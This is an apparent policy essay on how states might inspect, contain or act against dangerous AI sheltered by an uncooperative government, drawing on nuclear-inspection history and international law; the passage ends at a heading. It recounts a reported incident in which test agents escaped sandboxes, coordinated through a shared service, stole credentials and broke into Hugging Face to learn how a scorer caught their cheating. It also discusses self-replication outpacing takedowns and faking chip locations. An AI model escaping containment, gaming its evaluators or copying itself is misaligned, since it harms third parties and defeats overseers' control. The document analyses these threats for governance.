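# Responding to dangerous AI systems sheltered by an uncooperative state

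## What it means for a state to shelter a dangerous AI

A state shelters a dangerous AI system when the system runs on its territory, does or threatens serious harm, and the government lets nobody else inspect it or shut it down. That government is the host state. The governments that want to inspect, contain or stop the system are the responding states. As of December 2026 there is no known case. Governments have long dealt with countries that turned away nuclear inspectors or tolerated criminal hackers, and those disputes are the closest guide to what might work. The main weakness of the comparison is that an AI is software, so whoever holds it can copy it.

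Responding states put pressure on the host state because there may be no one else they can pressure. Deterrence works on an adversary that notices threats, weighs the consequences and changes its behavior, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that an AI outside human control would do any of this. Sanctions and lawsuits matter only if they affect the people who keep the system running.

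### What an AI needs in order to run

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until someone loads it onto compute, meaning specialised chips with the power and cooling to run them. An agent, a model set up to take actions on computers as well as answer questions, also needs a network connection to reach anything outside the building. Someone must also pay for the computing, though some researchers expect some agents to earn enough to cover their own. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI operating worldwide would need data centres, networks, power, robots and factories, but that some of these alone could keep one running locally.

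A host state supplies some of what the AI needs to run, including land, electricity from the national grid, and perhaps chips and a budget. It protects the rest by not intervening. Its police do not raid the building, its courts do not order the operator to hand over the weights, and its telecoms regulator does not disconnect the cable.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers in the file) and uses 49 billion of them for each word or word fragment it processes. The cloud company Lambda lists a single server as the minimum hardware for running it. vLLM's deployment guide, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, gives the file size as about 960 gigabytes and lists several set-ups with eight chips. Processing each fragment takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter used,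 or roughly 100 billion operations. Training requires about three times as many per fragment, and the developer has to repeat it for trillions of fragments.

The largest training run that Epoch AI, a research group, lists is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. The usual yardstick for computing capacity is Nvidia's H100 chip, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates at 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision. One H100-equivalent is that much capacity, whatever the chip. For eight of them, running at full rated speed, a training run of Grok 4's size would take

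$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{8\times1.979\times10^{15}\ \text{per second}}\approx 3.2\times10^{10}\ \text{seconds}\approx 1{,}000\ \text{years}.$$

A server can run a leading model even though it could never have trained one. A model larger than V4 Pro would need more servers, but far fewer than a training site has.

This matters for what a shutdown achieves. Some systems need thousands of chips working together, and only a limited number of buildings can hold them. Others fit on a few servers, and then the building matters less than the file. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, draw the line at replication. If an agent depends on one machine or one account, switching that off disables it, however much money it has. If it can start copies of itself elsewhere, it persists as long as

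$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}}>\lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

that is, as long as new copies come up faster than others can take them down.

Copies of a dangerous AI could run on plenty of computing power elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But each copy needs chips and electricity, so closing a large site still shrinks an operation, perhaps from a thousand agents to ten, even when the model itself would fit in a cupboard.

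### Why the host does not stop it

Some host states cannot act against a dangerous AI system. The government may lack the technicians to find the system, or have no real authority over the province, company or army unit that runs it. It may still refuse foreign help, because accepting would give foreigners access to its networks.

Other hosts could send in the police at any time but look away, because the victims live abroad and the operators cause no trouble at home. Such a government would lose little by stopping the system, so it is the most likely to give way under moderate pressure. A host that uses the system is harder to move. It may not have built the system, but it takes a share of the stolen data, the money or the research, and it will want something in return for giving them up. A host that runs the system as its own project, with a ministry in charge and a budget, is the hardest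 to move, because responding states are asking it for something close to disarmament.

These cases are difficult to tell apart from outside. A government that chooses to ignore the system will say that it cannot act, and one that started by ignoring it may come to rely on what the system brings in. The cases can also overlap, as when a state owns the project and wrongly believes it is in charge.

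### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The closest thing to a real example happened in July 2026, when agents left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No hostile state was involved. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

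According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents turned the one service they shared, which fetched software packages, into a message board and, from 8 July, a route to the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process its datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories.

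Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating but believed the automatic scorer would detect the cheating, so they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

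Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) shows how much a victim can do alone. The company closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and told the police, but it still did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the next day the two companies compared the credentials each had found and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests and cut the research environment's outbound network access. By 23 July it had reported the model family shut down and locked its weights, and on 25 July it completely stopped training and running the model chiefly responsible. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed.

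All this was possible because the weights had stayed put. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional observes that the agents never copied themselves or looked for replacement compute, so as a last resort someone could have switched off the machines in person. "OpenAI's own hardware" is a loose description, since Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the compute OpenAI uses. If anything, that made the shutdown easier, because the cloud companies could have switched off the machines too.

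OpenAI was slow to act even though it was a willing and well-staffed owner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced it to the agents, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) dates the first probing of Hugging Face to May.

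If the same servers had been in a country whose government refused to help, Hugging Face could still have done everything it did by 16 July, because all of that work took place inside its own network. It might also have traced the attack to an address, because OpenAI's hostname appeared in its investigation. But it would have had no confirmation from whoever ran the servers, and no records of what the agents were trying to get. Its report to the police would have led only to a request that the host government ignored.

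No one outside the country could have ended the runs either. Wijk and colleagues found that many had finished on their own by the morning of 12 July. But an operator who wanted more could have launched a new batch with the stolen credentials already on file. Responding states would have had to act on whatever they could reach from abroad, or try to influence the government.

### What a response can aim at

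"Deal with the AI" can mean several different things, and a host may accept one and refuse another.

The mildest demand is for an inspection. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. METR, the evaluation organisation where two of them work, thinks a thorough inquiry needs more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the requirements as the ability to run the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. A government guarding a secret project would find all of these alarming.

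Containing a system means keeping it from reaching anything while it continues to exist and perhaps to run. OpenAI's network cut did this. Outsiders can partly contain a system without the host's consent by blocking traffic at their end. Gruetzemacher warns that containment only gains time, and that responders who lift it before removing the threat are back where they began. He also notes that an AI working against responders might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices.

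A stopped model can be run again unless every copy is deleted. OpenAI itself stopped short of deletion. It moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations, which keeps the model available for study. The difference is serious between states because inspectors can see that a building has powered down, but they can't prove that no copy remains when a 960-gigabyte file fits on a portable drive. A state that demands deletion must therefore rely partly on trust.

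Preventing a repeat is another separate aim, and it lasts the longest. It concerns which AI systems the host state may build or run afterward, and who may check that it complies.

### Who decides that a system is dangerous

No court or agency is charged with declaring an AI system dangerous and binding other states to that finding. The UN Security Council could call a system a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision. In practice, each government would judge for itself whether a system is dangerous.

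They would not start from a shared definition of loss of control, the usual name for the worst case. The term means roughly that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI that acts on its own, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts any system that operates beyond the scope its developers intended. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Gruetzemacher follows, requires that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's agents clearly meet the bill's definition but hardly meet the report's, since the company switched them off within days of noticing.

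Opinions about that incident differ as much as the definitions do, although the facts are unusually well documented. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its benchmark too aggressively. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* points out that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report.

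A host can use this disagreement to its advantage, but its doubts may also be sincere. Hyperdimensional expects some readers to dismiss warnings about rogue agents as hype from American laboratories that want to shut down freely available rivals and raise their own valuations. A foreign government has more reason to be suspicious than those readers. The states demanding entry may be home to its competitors, their inspectors would see its chips and model weights, and the evidence against it may come from intelligence services that will not reveal their sources. It will also remember that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

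### An invented case: State H

State H has a data centre of 2,000 H100-equivalents. AI agents running there break into the computer systems of hospitals and companies in other countries. H calls the site a national research asset, denies that it has harmed anyone, and refuses all visits.

The site is small. It would draw about three megawatts, as much as a few thousand homes, and could look ordinary from the air. Training a model of Grok 4's size there would take four years at the chips' full rated speed, and in practice a decade or more. For comparison, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. So unless H's model is modest, H probably downloaded, bought or stole the weights, which means somebody else probably has them too.

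The site could easily run the model. If the chips are Nvidia H200s, which are as fast as the H100 and have more memory, the site has 250 eight-chip servers. Each server could run a model as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro for many agents at once, so shutting down 249 of them would still leave a working copy.

H's statements suggest that this is a state project, but H might say the same if it were merely tolerating the operators, or if its engineers had tried to stop the agents and failed. If H's staff can switch the agents off whenever they like, there has been no loss of control, and the responding states face the more familiar problem of a government that lets its machines attack foreigners. Those states can see the break-ins, but not who gives the orders or whether a copy of the weights has already left the facility.

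## What happens when a state refuses inspectors

The responding states would first ask to send inspectors to State H's data centre to learn who gives the orders there and whether a copy of the model has left it. Governments have made similar requests about nuclear programmes for decades, mostly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. North Korea refused inspectors, Iraq let them in under threat of force, and Iran has kept them out of its most important sites since Israel and the United States bombed those sites in 2025.

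### From declaration to the Security Council

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise not to acquire any. They also accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's system for checking that promise. Each state first declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material and compare their measurements with the declaration. They also leave seals and cameras so they will know if anyone moves material between visits.

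If the measurements and the declaration disagree, the Agency asks for an explanation. If doubts remain, it can request a special inspection, which may include places the state never declared. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), which covers the dispute with North Korea, reproduces the rules. The Agency can request a special inspection if its information is "not adequate" for it to do its job, without having to show that the state has hidden anything. But it can enter extra places only "in agreement with" the state, and its inspectors have no power to force their way in.

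When a state refuses inspectors, the matter goes to the Agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can call the visit essential and urgent, and can then find the state in non-compliance. It can also find that the Agency is unable to verify that no material has gone into weapons, even without evidence that any has. The Agency's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, the only body in this process that can impose sanctions or authorise force.

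### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. It submitted its first declaration a month later. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), officials showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which they said they had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

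Within about two months of starting work, the inspectors had reason to doubt North Korea's account of its plutonium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and operators extract it by dissolving the fuel. This step, called reprocessing, leaves radioactive waste. Both the plutonium and the waste carry traces of how long the fuel spent in the reactor and when it was reprocessed. In North Korea's samples, the traces in the plutonium didn't match those in the waste, and neither matched the declared history of the fuel. The Agency concluded that there had been several rounds of reprocessing and that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted. It could not tell whether the undeclared amount was only grams or the kilograms needed for a bomb.

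The IAEA could have settled the matter by examining more nuclear waste. American satellite images showed two structures of a type usually used to store such waste, which the North Koreans had tried to disguise by planting trees. IAEA officials got into one of them in September 1992 but saw only the ground floor, and later learned that the building also had an underground level. North Korea refused a fuller visit because the site was military and because the IAEA was using information from another country. The IAEA offered arrangements to protect military secrets at the site, but North Korea still refused.

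On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the Agency's Director General, requested a special inspection of both sites. The Agency had never before used the procedure to look for undeclared material. The Board backed Blix on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the NPT. On 1 April, nine months after the first discrepancies, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council voted to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

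North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect and let inspectors return to the sites it had declared, but they could do less and less there. The IAEA told its members in 1994 that North Korea had agreed to checks at the reprocessing plant in February and then blocked them in March. The remaining evidence was the fuel still inside the reactor, which could have shown whether it was the original load or a replacement. In May the operators unloaded it so hastily that nobody could reconstruct its history. The IAEA has never been able to verify the 1992 declaration.

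The United States then proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. A visit to Pyongyang by former president Jimmy Carter reopened talks, which produced the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze three working plants (a small reactor, the reprocessing plant and a fuel factory) and construction of two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to provide heavy fuel oil and to organize an international consortium that would supply two modern power reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion.

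The freeze did a lot to limit North Korea's plutonium production. Fischer writes that one of the unfinished reactors was due to open in 1995 and could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. If it had opened on time and run as designed, which is a generous assumption, it would have made roughly 300 kilograms by the end of 2002. Besides costing money, the deal meant that inspectors would have to wait at least five to seven years to see the waste sites. In Fischer's account, the United States decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, but could not accept North Korea making more. American critics complained that North Korea was getting paid to stop something it should never have started, but they had no convincing alternative.

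Inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear complex for eight years but could confirm only that the frozen plants were idle. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records 17 rounds of technical talks that made no progress on the main questions about North Korea's past nuclear activities. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The consortium then stopped its oil shipments. In December North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and the next month it announced that it had left the NPT.

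North Korea reported its first nuclear test in October 2006. Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new agreement among six countries and sealed the plants again, but in September 2008 North Korea had them remove the seals from the reprocessing plant. The last inspectors left on 16 April 2009.

Since then the Agency has monitored North Korea from outside the country. In April 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, estimated the arsenal at a few dozen warheads, Euronews (2026) reported. In August the Agency identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), it did so by comparing satellite images with photographs that North Korean state media had published of Kim Jong Un's visit to the building. The satellite images showed only the building's exterior, so the Agency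 knew what was inside only because North Korea had chosen to publish the photographs.

### Iraq

Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material it declared but missed a large secret weapons programme. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The IAEA handled nuclear disarmament, and a new UN commission handled chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Both had the right to go anywhere in the country.

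Iraq still obstructed the inspectors. In September 1991 its forces held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not give back documents about the nuclear programme. But obstruction hurt Iraq, which was under a near-total trade embargo and faced American and British air strikes. By 1998 inspectors had removed Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material, taken apart what remained of the bomb programme, and supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

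Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. In July 1995 it began to admit that it had, after inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that it had imported tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. This example is useful for the AI case because the evidence came from the sellers, so Iraq could not withhold it.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before an American and British bombing campaign, and Iraq did not let them back until November 2002, when an invasion looked likely. In less than four months they made hundreds of visits, found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and began destroying missiles that flew further than the UN allowed. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway.

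The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, without inspectors present or adequate records to prove it. The inspectors working in Iraq before the invasion therefore could not rule out hidden weapons, even though they had found none. A host state that deleted a dangerous model in private would have the same difficulty proving it.

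### Iran

In Iran, the Agency lost track of material it had already measured. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and sites, and on the same day Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began its bombing campaign that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

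The IAEA pulled its inspectors out of Iran for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation by law. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes the partial recovery that followed. In September the two sides agreed procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board demanded a full account of its uranium. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, and none of the bombed ones. New American and Israeli strikes on 28 February halted their work again. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* reported in November 2026 that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station.

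The most worrying gap is the uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The Agency had itself verified all but eight kilograms of this. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock could supply about

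$$\frac{440.9\times0.60}{25}\approx 10\ \text{bombs}.$$

The Agency aims to notice within a month if one bomb's worth of uranium goes missing. By November 2026 it had not checked Iran's stock for 17 months. Commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels that had held some of this uranium, but they cannot show what the vehicles carry. Iran's centrifuges have been unaccounted for even longer, because Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in February 2021.

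The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. Four Western governments said in a joint statement, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the delay was meant to give Iran a chance to comply. The Board voted 23 to 3, with Russia and China against. Because both have a veto, the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran offers to resume inspections, but as part of a wider diplomatic deal.

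Iran says that normal inspections would endanger its security while threats continue. The IAEA replies that this does not legally excuse Iran from inspections, and Western governments answer that nothing technical prevents a visit. Iran's worry is still easy to understand. Bombs fell the day after the IAEA found Iran non-compliant, and *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran then turned on the agency and accused its Director General of partiality. Inspectors learn the layout of a site, which a government that expects an attack will be reluctant to reveal.

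### Why weights are harder to track than uranium

Nuclear inspectors do much of their work like auditors in a warehouse. They take the stock at the last check, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out, and compare the result with what is there now:

$$\text{unaccounted for}=(\text{opening stock}+\text{received}-\text{shipped})-\text{closing stock}.$$

Removing 25 kilograms of uranium leaves the closing stock 25 kilograms short, but when someone copies a model's weights, the original file remains and the inventory shows nothing missing. An inspector could check State H's site every day, find the model there each time, and still not know whether copies exist elsewhere.

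Copying is also fast. An ordinary data-centre connection of ten gigabits a second could send a file the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro abroad in 13 minutes. The Agency's one-month target makes sense for enriched uranium because turning it into a bomb takes time, but monthly visits would be useless against copying this fast. Inspectors would need equipment running continuously on the site's connections before the first copy left, and even that would not stop someone from carrying a copy out on a drive.

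Unlike plutonium, model weights don't carry evidence of their history. A computer's logs may record that someone copied a file, but the operator controls the logs and can delete them much more easily than North Korea obscured its reactor's history.

Hardware is a better target because AI chips are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for secret data centres, which would probably be hard to find. Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as visiting a data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave, but the host has to let them in. The paper also discusses chips whose location can be estimated from how quickly they answer signals from servers in known places,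 but the owner could fake the location by extracting the chip's secret key.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this, called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors rerun samples to test the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for anything forbidden. This could catch a large training run, which takes up most of a site for months. It is much worse at detecting a model that is merely running. One eight-chip server is 0.4 percent of State H's 2,000 chips, so if the accounts were off by 1 percent, two servers full of agents could run unnoticed.

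Another of their proposals would not stop the agents, because it would slow the connections between groups of chips enough to prevent large-scale training but deliberately leave the chips able to run finished models. For running models, they suggest keeping the weights securely inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. That is good advice for a state that wants to avoid becoming State H, but it is too late to help anyone already dealing with State H.

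### What outsiders could detect without consent

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into six largely independent layers, each meant to provide evidence even if the others fail. Most of the layers require some cooperation from the host state.

| Layer | How it would work | What it needs from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record traces of what they run | Suitable chips, and access to the records |
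| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Installation on site |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, which has to fit the declared work | Installation on site |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations in confidence | Nothing, though the employees take a risk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Access to the employees |
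| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Nothing |

Without the state's consent, responding states would have to rely on intelligence and whistleblowers, supplemented by satellites and public records. Baker and colleagues think the human sources could be ready soonest, but call their effectiveness unclear. The layers built on chips and devices could eventually give firmer evidence, but a state could probably evade them until researchers solve a long list of problems. All six layers are meant for operations that use thousands of chips for several months, and State H, with 2,000 chips, is at the bottom of that range.

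The responding states could learn a fair amount about H's hardware from outside. If H bought its chips openly, the seller knows how many it shipped, much as Iraq's suppliers knew about the growth medium. Satellites could photograph the building and its power lines, although a three-megawatt building might not stand out. Victims such as Hugging Face would have the best evidence of what the agents do. But to learn which model is running or how many copies exist, the responding states would need someone on the inside or a way into H's computers.

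### Acting on a refusal

A refusal is ambiguous evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest handling it as nuclear diplomacy does. An AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation, and other states could presume that the refusing state is hiding a more serious one. Otherwise a violator could escape the consequences by refusing inspectors. They also want safeguards against abuse when a verification tool can be used for enforcement, such as requiring several parties to approve its use.

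The presumption of guilt would have been right about North Korea and badly wrong about Iraq in 2003. Iraq had acted for years as if it had something to hide, partly because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. An AI host could have more ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as smuggled chips, a stolen but harmless model, or military work unrelated to the agents. A refusal is therefore a poor reason to bomb the suspected site, but a good reason to block the host's traffic and tighten controls on its chips, since those steps do limited damage if the suspicion is wrong.

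State H has not signed any agreement of this kind. It has made no declaration for inspectors to check against their measurements, and its refusal violates no rule. The responding states would have to negotiate every term of a visit, and they could model their request on the 1994 freeze. H would let inspectors count the 250 servers, seal them and leave cameras. In exchange, the responding states would postpone their questions about where the model came from and whom it had attacked. H could keep most of its secrets, and it might even welcome the help if its engineers have lost control of the agents.

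Such a freeze would stop the agents at that site as long as H left the seals intact, and the responding states would learn quickly if H broke them. It would not cover any server rooms that H had not disclosed, just as the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see uranium enrichment elsewhere.

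## What international law allows, and what a treaty could add

State H breaks no agreement by keeping inspectors out, but it may be breaking international law by letting AI agents attack hospitals abroad from its territory. The responding states need to know whether it is, because several of the measures they could take against H are lawful only in response to a breach.

### What a host owes other states

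In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible. The Court reasoned that Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and it had not warned the ships. The Court relied on every state's general duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

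Britain could not investigate on Albanian soil, so the Court let it use circumstantial evidence of what Albania knew. Responding states could use the same kind of evidence to argue that State H knows about the danger, since it has heard their complaints and calls the site a national asset. But after the explosions, the British navy also swept the channel for mines to use as evidence, without Albania's permission, and the Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. By the same reasoning, responding states may not break into H's data centre just to find out what is there.

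Governments disagree about whether the Corfu Channel duty binds them in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts wrote in 2015 that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but listed this among voluntary norms. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat the duty as law. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general legal obligation, and Britain and Israel have expressed similar doubts. If the United States led the campaign against State H, H could cite the 2021 statement in response.

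Where the duty does apply, it requires only reasonable effort, so a host that tries to shut the agents down and fails has probably met it. It is less clear what a host owes if it can't shut them down alone but turns away foreign technicians.

### When the AI's acts are the state's own

A state that carries out an attack is responsible for the attack itself, which is much more serious than being responsible for failing to stop one. Lawyers distinguish between the two using the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them.

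Under the Articles, a state is responsible for its own agencies even when they exceed their instructions. It is responsible for a private group only if the group acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the group's conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the Court did not hold it responsible for their abuses, because there was no proof that it had directed the operations in which the abuses occurred. Adoption is easier to show. The Court found that militants' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 became an act of the Iranian state once Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, endorsed it.

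The Articles do not mention AI. On the simplest reading, an AI is equipment, and responsibility depends on who is operating it. If a ministry runs the agents, their break-ins are probably the state's own acts even if nobody ordered them, much as a state is responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders. If a private company runs them, the state is responsible only for failing to stop the company. Agents that nobody can control any longer are the hardest case, although a state that built and launched them could hardly deny responsibility for the result.

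State H has not adopted the agents' attacks as Iran adopted the embassy seizure, because it denies that they happened.

### Replies that stop short of force

Any state may take unfriendly steps that break no rule, such as expelling diplomats, ending aid, refusing to sell chips or blocking the host's internet traffic at its own border. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it requires no proof that the host has done anything wrong.

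Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty or breaking into the host's servers to disable the agents, but the host's own breach of international law excuses them. In 1978, for example, an arbitral tribunal accepted an American plan to ban some Air France flights after France had stopped a Pan Am service.

Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the host to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, aim at making the host comply and, as far as possible, be reversible, and they may not involve force. A state that acts on a mistaken accusation has itself broken the law, so acting on weak evidence about who runs the agents is a legal risk as well as a practical one. The Commission left open whether countries that have suffered no injury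 may also take countermeasures. In 2019, Estonia argued that they may do so in cyberspace, and France said that they may not.

If the host has committed no breach, a state can still plead necessity. It must show that breaking a rule was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and that it did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The Commission's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck outside its territorial waters to burn the oil, and nobody protested.

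A state cannot plead necessity if it helped to cause the danger. This could prevent a government from using that defense if its own laboratory trained the model and then failed to protect the weights.

Hungary's experience shows how hard it is to plead necessity for a future danger. In 1989 it stopped work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, citing the risk to its environment and water supply. The International Court of Justice ruled against it in 1997 because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The Court did accept that a distant danger can be imminent if it is already certain to arrive, but few forecasts about AI are that certain.

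### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, which no single government can do. Once it finds a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force, even if no one has broken the law. It could order State H to admit inspectors, much as it ordered the Taliban in 1999 to hand over Osama bin Laden.

The Council has also made rules that bind all states. In 2004 it required every state, even those that had never joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to keep these weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on dangerous AI would apply to State H without its consent. It would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so a reliable ally among those five could block it.

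### Self-defence and the question of an armed attack

Without the Security Council's authorization, the usual legal ground for force is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the state defending itself must report it to the Council. Other countries may help if the attacked state asks them to.

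Most break-ins by AI agents would not be armed attacks. Cyber operations can qualify when they kill people, seriously injure them or significantly damage property, according to Terranova's summary of widely accepted examples in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*. Agents that caused deaths by disabling hospital equipment could meet that test, but the theft of data from Hugging Face would fall far short of it. Some governments hold that a series of smaller attacks can add up to an armed attack, which would help a victim of continual attacks by agents.

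States have been cautious about treating cyberattacks as armed attacks. In 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals and led them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Britain blamed North Korea but did not treat the episode as an armed attack.

The Charter's wording suggests that the attack must already have happened, but Terranova notes that an imminent attack is widely accepted as enough. The American politician Daniel Webster set out the classic test after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some governments now prefer a looser test that also takes into account how grave the attack would be and whether there will be a later chance to prevent it.

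The looser test would be too easy to meet for AI. Someone could copy a dangerous model abroad in minutes, after which a strike on the original site would achieve little. A responding state could therefore truthfully say, from the day the model existed, that this was its last chance to act, even if nobody meant to use the model. The ease of copying also undermines the case for force, because a copy may have left already, and a strike that cannot avert the danger is hard to call necessary.

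So a dangerous capability does not count as an imminent attack under either test. Responding states would need evidence that the agents, or the people running them, were preparing a specific, lethal attack.

### The unwilling or unable doctrine

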